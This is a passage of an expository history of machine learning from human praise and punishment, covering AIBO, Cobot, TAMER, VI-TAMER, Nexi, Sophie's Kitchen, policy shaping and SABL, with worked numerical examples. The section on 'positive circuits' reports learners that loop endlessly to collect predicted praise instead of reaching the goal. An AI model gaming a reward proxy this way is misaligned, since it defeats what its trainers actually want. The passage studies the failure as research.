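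For the choice of objects, the program builds a *decision tree*, a series of questions about an object's features. It chooses the questions that best separate the cases the player praised from those the player punished. Here is an invented record of four meals:

| Food | Whose it was | Player's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | The player's village | −1 |
| Sheep | The player's village | −1 |
| Cow | A neighbouring village | +1 |
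| Grain | A neighbouring village | +1 |

Grouping the meals by type of food puts the two cows together, although one earned a slap and the other a stroke. Grouping them by owner correctly separates all four cases. The program therefore groups meals by owner, and predicts praise for eating a neighbour's sheep, which the animal has never tried. A table with a separate entry for each kind of meal could not make that prediction.

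Because the program learns so much from only four signals, it may infer the wrong reason for the feedback. The player might have slapped the animal because it had already eaten enough, and both of those meals happened to come from the player's own village. The tree would then contain a false rule about ownership until later feedback contradicted it. Feedback could change what the animal ate and when, but it could not teach a kind of action that the programmers had not built.

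### What AIBO learned from its owner

Sony's AIBO, a four-legged robot dog, went on sale in 1999. Owners could praise or scold it through a touch sensor on its head, and Sony promoted it as a pet that would learn and mature in their company. But a patent from Sony's researchers, *Training of autonomous robots*, describes AIBO in its usual mode as switching between a very large set of ready-made behaviours, based on its internal drives and the opportunities around it, in a manner "programmed beforehand".

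This makes it hard to trust an owner's impression that the robot has learned. AIBO chased and kicked balls fairly often but rarely performed some of its dances and gymnastic moves. If an owner patted it for kicking a ball and it soon kicked another, the pat may have made no difference. Showing that the pat mattered would require comparing the robot with others that nobody had patted. AIBO was also programmed to be attracted to red objects, so some owners used one to lead it around, which required no learning.

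### Clicker training on a robot dog

In 2002, Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues at Sony's laboratory in Paris, working with animal behaviour researchers in Budapest, published a method for teaching an enhanced AIBO tricks that it rarely performed. They called it robotic clicker training. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a similar method, in which a wheeled robot learned several tasks as a trainer's well-timed rewards changed its built-in sequences of actions.

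The Paris group first considered other ways to train a dog. Many owners repeat "sit" while pushing the dog's rear to the floor, but the dog hears the word while still standing and cannot tell which part of its behaviour the word refers to. Professional trainers usually teach the behaviour first and add the word afterwards. The researchers tried a simple version of this on a prototype, which performed behaviours at random while the trainer waited to name the right one. The wait was too long because there were many behaviours to choose from.

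Clicker training shortens the wait for a desired behaviour by rewarding steps towards it. It also helps with the delay between an action and its reward. A dog that turns its head to the right will be doing something else by the time a treat reaches its mouth. The trainer therefore uses a handheld clicker to make a short, distinctive sound as the dog turns, and can give the treat later. Smith and Davis (2008) distinguish three roles that trainers and psychologists have given the click. It may become rewarding in itself through its association with food, may mark which behaviour earned the food, and may bridge the gap until the food arrives. Even the click comes slightly late, because the trainer takes time to react.

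With a real dog, the trainer first clicks and gives a treat 20 to 50 times, until the sound alone excites the animal. This is Pavlovian conditioning, the process behind the conditioned-reflex machines of the 1950s. To teach the dog to spin clockwise, the trainer then clicks when it moves its head even slightly to the right. Once the dog does this consistently, the trainer clicks only when it turns its body, and keeps asking for more of the turn until the dog completes the circle and gets its treat. The trainer then adds the command word, and finally rewards the dog only when it performs the spin exactly and on command.

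On AIBO, the word "good" replaced the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" replaced the treat. The trainer could teach the robot the meaning of "good" by following it with a pat or "Bravo" more than 30 times, or could instead press the robot's left front foot twice to make the program register the next signal as its "click". Either way, the programmers had already decided how AIBO would respond to each kind of signal. "Good" made it explore behaviours close to the one it had just performed. "Bravo" or a pat made it store the behaviour, or the whole sequence, along with the command word the trainer said next.

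The click therefore directed the robot's search as well as marking a moment. *Autonomous robot* (European Patent Office, 2006), the European version of the patent, gives the example of teaching AIBO to dig by way of sitting and a greeting gesture. When the robot sits, the trainer says "good", and the robot tries behaviours close to sitting. One of these is the greeting, and the trainer says "good" again. When the robot then tries digging, the trainer pats its head and says the command.

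In a hypothetical example, if AIBO chose at random among 100 behaviours lasting five seconds each, a trainer would wait more than eight minutes on average for it to dig. If each behaviour instead had five close neighbours and the trainer guided the robot through three steps, it would need about 15 tries, or 75 seconds.

The saving depends on what the program treats as "close". The Paris group considered two definitions. One described each behaviour by characteristics such as its starting position, body part and purpose, so that similar behaviours lay near each other. The other was a graph of the transitions the robot could make, with a probability for each. If either definition puts digging far from sitting, praise for sitting sends the search in the wrong direction. The trainer also works with preprogrammed behaviours. AIBO could learn to dig on command or to perform a new sequence, but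 its programmers supplied the digging movement itself.

Kaplan and colleagues supported the method with a working prototype, but did not measure whether it took fewer signals or less time than another way of training the robot. The advantage of clicker training was not well established in animals either. In 2008 Smith and Davis knew of only two earlier studies of clicker training techniques, neither on dogs. In their own experiment, dogs trained with a clicker did not learn a simple task faster, but they kept up the behaviour for longer once rewards stopped. Because a simple task has little need to be taught in steps, the experiment did not show whether a clicker speeds up the teaching of a long sequence.

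### Blumberg's simulated dog

Bruce Blumberg and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab applied clicker training to an animated dog in *Integrated Learning for Interactive Synthetic Characters* (2002). Their program was closer to standard reinforcement learning than Kaplan's. It learned the values of actions much as Q-learning does, but it started with incomplete lists of situations and actions and added to them based on the trainer's rewards.

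The program used rewards to pick out spoken commands, because the dog had no built-in vocabulary and a microphone picks up many sounds unrelated to training. When an action earned a reward, the program treated a sound heard around the time of that action as a possible command and used it to build a model of the word. If the trainer said "down" as the dog lay down and then clicked, the recording became an example for that model. The program did not have to learn to recognise chatter that never accompanied a reward.

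The trainer could also create new movements, which the AIBO method did not allow. The program stored the dog's motion as a network of poses, with links between poses that could follow one another. The trainer could move a lure in front of the dog's nose to draw it along a new path through this network. If the trainer rewarded the dog, the program kept the path as a new action, which the trainer could then attach to a spoken command.

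Luring is closer to demonstration than to reward. The trainer shows the dog where to go, and the click only confirms that the path is worth keeping. This helps with the shortage of signals that Turing identified in 1950, because a single lure can specify a movement that the dog might never find by trial and error. Blumberg and colleagues showed that a person could teach the dog this way, but they did not compare how many clicks different learning methods needed or test whether a newcomer could train it as well as its builders could.

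## TAMER and learning a model of the trainer's approval, 2000 to 2013

When researchers began to log every reward and punishment, they found that people give rewards differently from a program. The earliest of these logs came from Cobot, a chat program that used its users' rewards directly in standard reinforcement learning. One of Cobot's developers, Peter Stone, later worked with W. Bradley Knox on TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's approval.

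### Cobot, a chat program with 254 trainers

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that opened in 1990. Its users move between rooms and type what their characters say and do, including hugging or comforting one another. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2006), by Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, describes Cobot, a program that spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. At first Cobot only responded to users, mainly with statistics about who interacted with whom. In May 2000 the researchers let it act on its own initiative, choosing from nine actions. It could raise a topic, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, start a word game known as a roll call, or stay quiet.

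Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also treated a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment, since users had been doing both to it for months. It acted only every few minutes to avoid irritating people, which allowed a simple rule for credit assignment in which every signal counted towards the latest action. This rule sometimes failed because Cobot also replied when users spoke to it, and some of them rewarded or punished a reply.

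Cobot had many trainers in one room, so the researchers had to decide whose approval should count. They gave each user a separate learner, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies learned for the users present. With a single shared learner, the most active trainers would have set Cobot's behaviour for everybody.

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. Users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, or one in twenty. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, and for most users Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random. But one user, "User M", gave feedback on 594 actions and clearly preferred roll calls. Under its policy for User M, Cobot chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time, and its behaviour shifted strongly towards them whenever User M was in the room. For "User S", feedback on just 69 actions raised the probability of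 a comment on the room from 11 to 38 per cent.

Reinforcement learning researchers normally judge success by whether average reward rises. In *Cobot*, the first report of the experiment, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues found that it fell, as did the total amount of feedback, both praise and punishment. This happened even with Users M and S, whose preferences Cobot had learned. The researchers suggest two causes. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could bore them by August. Satisfied users also saw no need to keep praising correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake, so silence could be a sign that Cobot had learned well.

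### How TAMER predicts the trainer's verdict

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) proposed treating each button press as a label on recent behaviour. Their method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), assumes that the trainer has a function H(s, a), which gives the reward they would assign to action a in state s. H is unknown, so the program estimates it from the rewards it receives, using *regression*, which fits a function to examples in order to predict numbers. The estimate, Ĥ, is an early example of a reward model.

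At every time step, the basic algorithm does the following:

1. It reads h, the total human reward since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts the reward that Ĥ predicted from h, and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new state and uses Ĥ to predict the reward for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

When h is zero, the program skips the update, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. If Ĥ were a table with one entry for each state and action, this would be the Q-learning update with a discount factor of 0 and no updates on silence. But Knox and Stone used a formula that generalises. It describes each action by a set of numerical *features*, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, and adds up the results. (Deep TAMER, a later version, replaced this formula with a deep neural network.)

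Here is an invented example from Tetris, in which a player fits falling pieces into rows and each completed row disappears. Suppose there are only two features, the number of holes a placement creates and the number of rows it clears. Each feature's weight starts at zero, and each update adds 0.1 × error × the feature's value to that weight.

| Placement | Trainer's reward | Prediction | Error | Weight for holes | Weight for rows |
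|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates 2 holes, clears no row | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Creates 1 hole, clears 1 row | +1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

For the next piece, Ĥ predicts 0 for a placement that neither creates a hole nor clears a row, 0.04 for one that does both, and 0.12 for one that clears a row without creating a hole. The program chooses the last of these, although it has never tried a placement like it. After two presses, Ĥ can predict a value for every possible placement on every possible board. When the trainer praised the program's second placement for clearing a row, the update also wrongly made the program more tolerant of holes, because the features of a rewarded action share the credit. Later signals have to separate the effects of the two features.

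The algorithm includes no random exploration. Knox and Stone found that a good trainer makes it unnecessary, because punishing a bad action eventually lowers its predicted approval below that of another action, which the program then tries. But a trainer who is happy with a mediocre action, not knowing that a better one exists, will keep praising it, and the program will keep choosing it.

Ĥ also does not have to match the size of the trainer's rewards. The program only needs to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, which is why a few dozen rough signals can be enough. Knox and colleagues reported no appreciable learning when the program predicted approval from the state alone. They pointed out that the trainer would then have to rank every state correctly through rewards, which is far more work than indicating the best action in each one.

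### Spreading a late signal over recent actions

In the Tetris experiments, the program placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could respond to each placement before the next one. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car is stuck between two hills and has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The program chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so the car had taken several more actions by the time a trainer reacted to one.

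TAMER handles this by assuming a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. The credit for each recent step is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it, which is the area under the distribution between the start and end of that step. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses the button just as a step ends, the credit works out as follows:

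| Step | Time before the press | Overlap with the 0.2 to 0.6 second window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 |
| Four earlier | 0.60 to 0.75 s | none | 0 |

Suppose the car pushed left in the two steps with a credit of 0.375 each and right in the step with a credit of 0.25, and the trainer pressed "good". The algorithm combines the steps into one example that is 75 per cent "left" and 25 per cent "right", and compares its prediction for that example with the reward. If we ignore the car's position, start both weights at zero and use a learning rate of 0.2, the weight for pushing left rises by 0.15 and the weight for pushing right by 0.05.

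If the trainer was praising the push to the right, the update mostly rewards the wrong action. Later key presses will credit that push alongside different actions, so its weight should recover over many signals. SNARC, the 1951 machine with the fading capacitors, gave the most credit to whatever had happened last. TAMER gives no credit to anything in the 0.2 seconds before a key press, because nobody can see an action, judge it and press a key that fast.

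A flat window only crudely approximates human reaction times. Knox and colleagues had proposed a curve with a long tail for slow responses, based on a psychologist's measurements of how long people took to search a display and press a button. They also suggested measuring each trainer's reaction time and adjusting the curve to fit.

Knox later changed how TAMER handles silence. In experiments from 2012, the program updated Ĥ at every step, whether or not the trainer had given a reward. Silence therefore pulled the predicted reward for an action towards zero, and the trainer had to keep giving rewards to keep it high. Cobot's users had tended not to keep giving rewards.

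### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained the Tetris program and nineteen trained the Mountain Car program, using two keys on a keyboard. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program a computer. The trainers knew nothing about the programs' features or learning algorithm. They knew how Knox and Stone would score each task, but the programs never received that score.

In Tetris, each trainer practised on two programs before training the one that counted. By its third game, that program cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for learners that used only the game's score:

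| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average per game | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method search for a good policy by having many candidate policies play complete games and keeping those that score well. They learned nothing useful in their first 500 games, but eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER.

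TAMER's early lead needs some qualification. The count of three games leaves out the trainers' practice games. Another research group had built a learner that cleared about 42 lines in its third game without a human trainer, but rejected it because its performance collapsed by the fifth game. TAMER's performance also depends heavily on the trainer. In a later Tetris experiment, eight of 27 trainers could not get the program to clear even ten lines a game.

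TAMER stopped learning when its trainers stopped giving feedback, and most had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could train the program to play any better. A coded score can keep distinguishing good placements from slightly better ones for thousands of games, long after a person has run out of patience or can no longer see the difference.

The Mountain Car comparison was better controlled, because Knox and Stone ran both methods themselves with the same features. They compared TAMER with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, which received a coded reward of −1 for every time step before the car reached the top. They tuned one copy of Sarsa to do well over the first three attempts and another to do well over twenty. Each trainer taught three programs, the first for practice, over twenty attempts per program.

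On average, the human-trained programs consistently beat the copy tuned for three attempts. They beat the copy tuned for twenty during the first five attempts, then performed about as well as it did. The programs from the five best trainers outperformed both copies, while those from the five worst fell somewhat behind the copy tuned for twenty. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

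Sarsa had the advantage of prior tuning, which these results don't include. Each copy went through at least fifty rounds of adjustment before its first recorded attempt, so a person who wanted a car to climb a hill once would have finished sooner with TAMER.

Both experiments therefore suggest that human reward is better for learning a reasonable policy quickly, and the Tetris results show how much a coded reward can add when one exists and trials are easy to run. In a 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, Knox reported two ways of combining human and coded reward that consistently did better than either alone.

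### Why TAMER considers only the immediate reward

TAMER is a myopic learner, with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone first defended this by arguing that trainers already consider an action's long-term consequences when they judge it. In 2012 they added an argument based on "positive circuits", their term for loops that collect praise.

Suppose a robot has to reach the exit of a maze, and its trainer gives a reward of 1 for every step that looks reasonable. The exit, where training ends, is five steps away. The robot could also walk in a circle forever and collect the same reward for each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the endless loop is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while the five steps to the exit are worth about 4.1.

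| Discount factor | Value of the endless loop | Value of five steps to the exit | Reward for the last step that would make the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.9 | 100 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the trainer would have to press the button a hundred times as the robot reached the exit just to make leaving as attractive as staying. With a factor of 1, the loop is worth an infinite amount, so no finite reward is enough. With a factor of 0, the two options tie, and the trainer can break the tie by praising steps towards the exit slightly more than steps around the circle. In the O'Reilly Radar interview *Brad Knox on creating a strong illusion of life*, Knox called it "weird" that praise for approaching the goal teaches the program never to reach it.

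A trainer could avoid the problem by ensuring that no loop earns more praise than punishment, but people do not naturally train this way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight whose Tetris programs barely cleared a line mostly praised them. An earlier experiment with a simulated kitchen robot had found a similar tendency.

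Earlier researchers had all discounted future human reward heavily, apparently without noticing that others did the same. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, and the others ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. The 0.99 was for an artificial limb controller that made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 13 per cent of its full value.

Knox and Stone tested the argument in two ways. First, they froze the 19 reward models that TAMER had learned from the Mountain Car trainers. They then ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on each model for 4,000 attempts, using 15 different discount factors and the model's predictions as the reward. This two-stage procedure amounts to RLHF in the strict sense, though it uses ratings of single actions instead of comparisons.

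With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car ran out of time on every attempt. With 0.99, 18 of them did. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars trained at a discount factor of 1, and all five were going round in a repeating pattern. For all 19 models, the car collected more predicted praise per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, so the algorithm was succeeding at its objective even though the car drove worse. Several programs had driven well early in training, before they fell into a loop.

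But those trainers had taught a myopic program, and might have pressed the buttons differently for one that looked ahead. So for the second test, Knox and Stone recruited 42 people online to train a simulated robot in a 30-square maze, with the discount factor set beforehand to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 0.9 was statistically significant, but with ten trainers or fewer in each group, the experiment could not establish a difference between 0 and 0.7.

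Some trainers adapted, and those who succeeded at high discount factors gave a larger share of their feedback as punishment. One of them, working at 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to have any effect. Still, 35 of the 42 finished reward models contained at least one loop with more praise than punishment. Half of the trainers who mostly punished the robot also created such a loop.

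### Teaching a goal instead of a route

A myopic learner can store only which action the trainer likes in each situation, so the trainer has to comment on every stretch of the route. If somebody blocks the corridor, the learner has no record of where the route was meant to lead. A learner that looks ahead could in principle learn that the exit is the goal and find another way there.

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone made this work in 2013 by sending the robot straight back to the start when it reached the goal, so that it could keep collecting rewards. In the five-step example with a discount factor of 0.9, the route to the exit becomes a loop worth 10, the same as walking in circles. If the trainer gives 2 instead of 1 for the last step, the route is worth about 11.6 and becomes the better choice. When training ended at the exit, the last step needed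 a reward of 10 to make the two options equal.

The program, VI-TAMER, learned Ĥ as before but planned ahead with it. Between moves, it swept through all 30 squares about 40 times, recalculating how much discounted praise could follow from each. Trainers were about equally successful at every discount factor below 1. This was the first time anyone had used only live human reward to consistently train a program that looked far ahead.

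Knox and Stone then tested what the successfully trained robots had learned besides the route. They started each robot from ten different squares that were not on the best path, some of which it might never have visited. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten. They also blocked the best path two squares before the goal, and 9 of the 19 found a way round. Only two robots trained at other discount factors did so, both at 0.9 or above. The first test is less conclusive because the robots may have explored the off-path squares to different extents during training. The second is stronger evidence because a robot could not reach the goal by following the trained route.

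The method depended on the maze being tiny. In a large task, a computer cannot update every state between moves, so it has to concentrate on those the robot could soon reach. When Knox and Stone imposed this restriction, the median number of moves before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. They again attribute this to the trainers giving mostly praise. Squares near the robot received most of the updates, so their estimated values rose, while distant squares kept their starting value of zero. As a result, the robot tended to stay where it was.

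Another experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. In the original maze, a trainer could get the robot to the goal by punishing every move, since reaching it was the quickest way to stop the punishment. With the pit added, the same strategy sends the robot into the pit. Returning the robot to the start after it reached the goal or the pit still gave the best results, provided the program could update every square.

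When training rounds ended at the goal or the pit, though, the restricted planner did better than the thorough one. Knox and Stone suspect that it was worse at finding the loops. A weaker optimiser can be safer when the objective is badly chosen. Knox and Stone later combined six experiments on these questions in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

### Nexi, a robot trained with a presentation remote

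In 2013 Knox tried TAMER on a physical robot. Nexi, a wheeled robot at the MIT Media Lab, could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, describes how Knox taught it to respond to an object that a person moved around the floor. The robot's only information about its surroundings was the object's distance and direction, which came from infrared cameras in the room. Knox held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. Other buttons switched learning off or stopped the robot in an emergency.

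For each action, the program stored the situations in which the robot had taken it and the reward credited to it. It predicted the reward in a new situation by averaging the most similar stored cases, reducing the influence of those that were less alike. Without this reduction, a few early punishments for moving forward could have stopped the robot from ever moving forward again, much as one crash could for the hobby robot MBX-1.

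Knox taught Nexi five behaviours by changing only the feedback and the way the object moved:

| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Active training | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Drive up to the object and stop in front of it | 27.3 min | 38.5 min |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 min | 11.4 min |
| Look away | Turn until it faced away from the object | 5.9 min | 7.9 min |
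| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object was in front of it | 4.7 min | 6.9 min |
| Magnetic control | Move away when the object came up behind it | 7.3 min | 16.4 min |

These times cover only the successful sessions, and the one trainer had invented the method. The result shows that an expert can teach a robot several simple behaviours in minutes with two buttons, but it does not show how long anyone else would need. The simple setup also helped, because with two measurements and four actions Nexi had far less to learn than a robot that sees through a camera.

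Nearly all of the failed sessions happened because Knox was judging one event while the program recorded another. Most often, the object had moved out of the cameras' range and the program kept using its last known position. A correct turn towards the object could then be recorded as a wrong one, and the reward for it went to the wrong situation. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and Knox then taught the other four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. By then Knox had also had more practice and found a better training strategy, so the shorter times were not due to the alarm alone.

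The other mismatch arose because Nexi took a moment to start moving after the program chose a new action. A trainer who saw it still turning left might punish a right turn that had already begun in software. The researchers made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see which action they were judging. TAMER's delay distribution could not have fixed this by itself, because it models the time a person takes to react, not the robot's delay in moving.

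Programs can also show trainers more about what they have learned. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues had the program display either its confidence in its actions or a summary of its past performance. Both displays changed how much feedback people gave and how well the program learned. Knox and colleagues planned to use the expressive face of the robot Nexi to signal its next action, so that a trainer could punish a harmful action before it happened.

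## What people mean when they praise or scold a machine, 2006 to 2019

A trainer may praise a robot for something it has yet to do, stay silent on purpose, or scold it for a move that earned praise the day before. TAMER treats a button press as a label on what the machine has just done, so a press that does not fit looks like an error. Yet each of these habits can be consistent, and a learner that misinterprets one will keep learning the wrong thing however many signals it collects. From 2006, researchers studied these habits and began to design learners that account for them.

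### Sophie's Kitchen

In 2006, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake (*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*). Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. She learned by ordinary Q-learning. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

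Players sent rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The program ignored these clicks, but the researchers recorded them to find out what players meant. The instructions said that players could give feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. Players were paid according to how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone after the training. All but one of them taught the task successfully.

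Many players gave instructions anyway. In interviews, they said they had clicked on an object to show Sophie what to use next. For eight of them, fewer than half of these object rewards were for the object Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence was that 15 of the 18 players praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Sophie had done nothing useful with the object yet, so the praise only made sense as a hint to pick it up.

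Q-learning cannot represent a hint about what to do next, because it treats praise as a reward for an action already taken. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf, and the player praises the empty bowl, meaning "take this next". At the learning rate used in the game, a full reward raises the Q-value for putting the flour down from 0 to 0.3, so Sophie becomes more likely to do it again. A better model of human reaction time would not help, because it would only assign the praise to an earlier action, when the player means one that Sophie has not yet taken.

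In a second paper with the main title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the simulated robot so that people could guide its next action as well as judge its last one. In a new user study, they found significant improvements on several measures of learning. Guidance might help by narrowing the robot's choices. If a person points at the bowl and this cuts the available actions from seven to two, a robot that tries them in random order needs 1.5 tries on average to find the right one, instead of four.

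Players also gave more praise than punishment, with positive rewards making up 69.8 per cent of the total on average. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counted against the researchers' first suspicion that she was earning more praise as she improved. Some players may have wanted to encourage the robot. Others may have stopped punishing it because it didn't react and so seemed to be ignoring them. To test the second explanation, the researchers planned an "undo" response, in which a robot scolded for picking something up would put it back down.

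Players gave more feedback as training went on, whereas Cobot's users had given less and less. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter of training many were giving about one for every action. They said they had gradually realised their feedback was working, although its effect often showed only when Sophie started a new attempt. Many also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed it made no difference. A trainer's signals can therefore change because the trainer is learning about the machine.

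### Policy shaping, and what mistakes cost

In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating each "right" or "wrong" from a trainer as uncertain evidence about which action is best. They describe the trainer by one number, the *consistency* C, which is the probability that a label matches the correct verdict. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones in a given state, the probability that it is right is

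C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula starts from even odds and assumes that the trainer's mistakes are independent of one another.

Suppose a trainer is right 80 per cent of the time. A right action then gets a "right" label four times as often as a wrong action does, so each net "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is right by four. Two net labels give odds of 16 to 1, or 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94 per cent. If the trainer is right only 60 per cent of the time, each net label multiplies the odds by 1.5, and seven net labels give odds of about 17 to 1, also about 94 per cent.

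Reaching a net total of seven takes far more than seven signals, because each mistake cancels a correct label. When the action is right, a trainer who labels correctly 60 per cent of the time adds one to the total with six signals in ten and subtracts one with the other four, for an average gain of 0.2 per signal. Reaching seven takes 7 / 0.2 = 35 signals on average. A trainer who is correct 80 per cent of the time gains 0.6 per signal and needs about three signals to reach a total of two.

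| How often the trainer is right | Net labels needed for 94% confidence | Average number of signals | Information per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.6% | 1 | 1.1 | 0.79 bits |
| 91.5% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.58 bits |
| 80% | 2 | 3.3 | 0.28 bits |
| 60% | 7 | 35 | 0.03 bits |

The last column adjusts Turing's limit of one bit per signal for the trainer's mistakes, using the standard formula 1 + C log₂ C + (1 − C) log₂(1 − C), where C is the share of signals that are correct. A trainer who guesses (C = 0.5) conveys no information. The information per signal is roughly proportional to the square of the trainer's margin over guessing. If accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent, that margin falls from 30 points to 10, so each signal carries about a tenth as much information and the learner needs about ten times as many signals.

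Noisy feedback reduces sample efficiency because the robot needs more signals to judge each action. A robot with ten states and five steering angles has fifty combinations of state and angle to check. At one signal every two seconds, the better trainer could settle all fifty to this standard in under six minutes, while the worse one would need almost an hour.

The top two rows use error rates from real trainers. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, had people teach a virtual animal to run towards objects as they appeared. They estimated that 8.5 per cent of explicit signals were wrong in their first two studies and 3.4 per cent in part of a third. One trainer admitted to hitting the wrong buttons at first. Human trainers in general probably make more errors than this, since anyone in these studies could see at a glance whether the animal had run the right way.

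More signals help only if the mistakes are independent. A trainer who misunderstands the task will make the same mistake every time, and 35 signals will then lead the learner to assign a high probability to the wrong answer. The learner also needs an accurate estimate of the trainer's reliability. If it assumes 80 per cent when the true figure is 60, then after two more favourable labels than unfavourable ones it will put the chance that the action is right at 94 per cent, when the actual chance is 69 per cent.

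Griffith and colleagues gave their learner a coded reward as well as a trainer's labels. The learner estimated from each source how likely every action was to be the best, then multiplied the two estimates. Suppose the estimates from the coded reward are 30 per cent for left and 70 per cent for right, while those from the labels are 94 and 6 per cent. The products are about 0.28 and 0.04, so the learner goes left about 87 per cent of the time.

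They tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A program acted as the trainer, so they could control how often it gave labels and how often the labels were right. When it labelled every action correctly, policy shaping learned faster than three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards. When the labels were barely better than guesses, policy shaping did about as well as a learner with no trainer, while the other methods sometimes did worse than that. When the program labelled half the actions and 80 per cent of its labels were right, policy shaping did best in Frogger, but one of the other methods beat it in Pac-Man.

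The rival methods also required the researchers to decide how many points a "right" was worth. For the method that added the label to the coded reward, the best value was 100 in Pac-Man and 1 in Frogger, where a higher value could trap the learner in an endless loop. Policy shaping avoids that choice, but the tests do not show how well it works with human feedback, because none of the feedback came from people.

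A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, which published the paper, objected that subtracting "wrong" labels from "right" ones turns them into values after all. The difference does resemble a running score, but the learner uses it only to judge one action in one state. It never passes the score back to the actions that led there, so a loop of praised steps does not become more attractive than a route that ends.

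### SABL and the meaning of silence

Policy shaping learns nothing from a step the trainer doesn't label. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues argued that silence can be informative. It means disapproval if the trainer praises good actions and ignores bad ones, but approval if the trainer only punishes mistakes.

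Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an apparently right action with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after an apparently wrong one with probability μ⁻. This gives

P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

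A trainer praises a right action with probability (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) and a wrong one with probability ε(1 − μ⁺). The trainer punishes a right action with probability ε(1 − μ⁻) and a wrong one with probability (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻). The table shows what a learner should conclude from each response if ε is 0.05 and the action was initially as likely to be right as wrong.

| Trainer's strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Right, given praise | Right, given punishment | Right, given silence |
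|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 14% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 86% |

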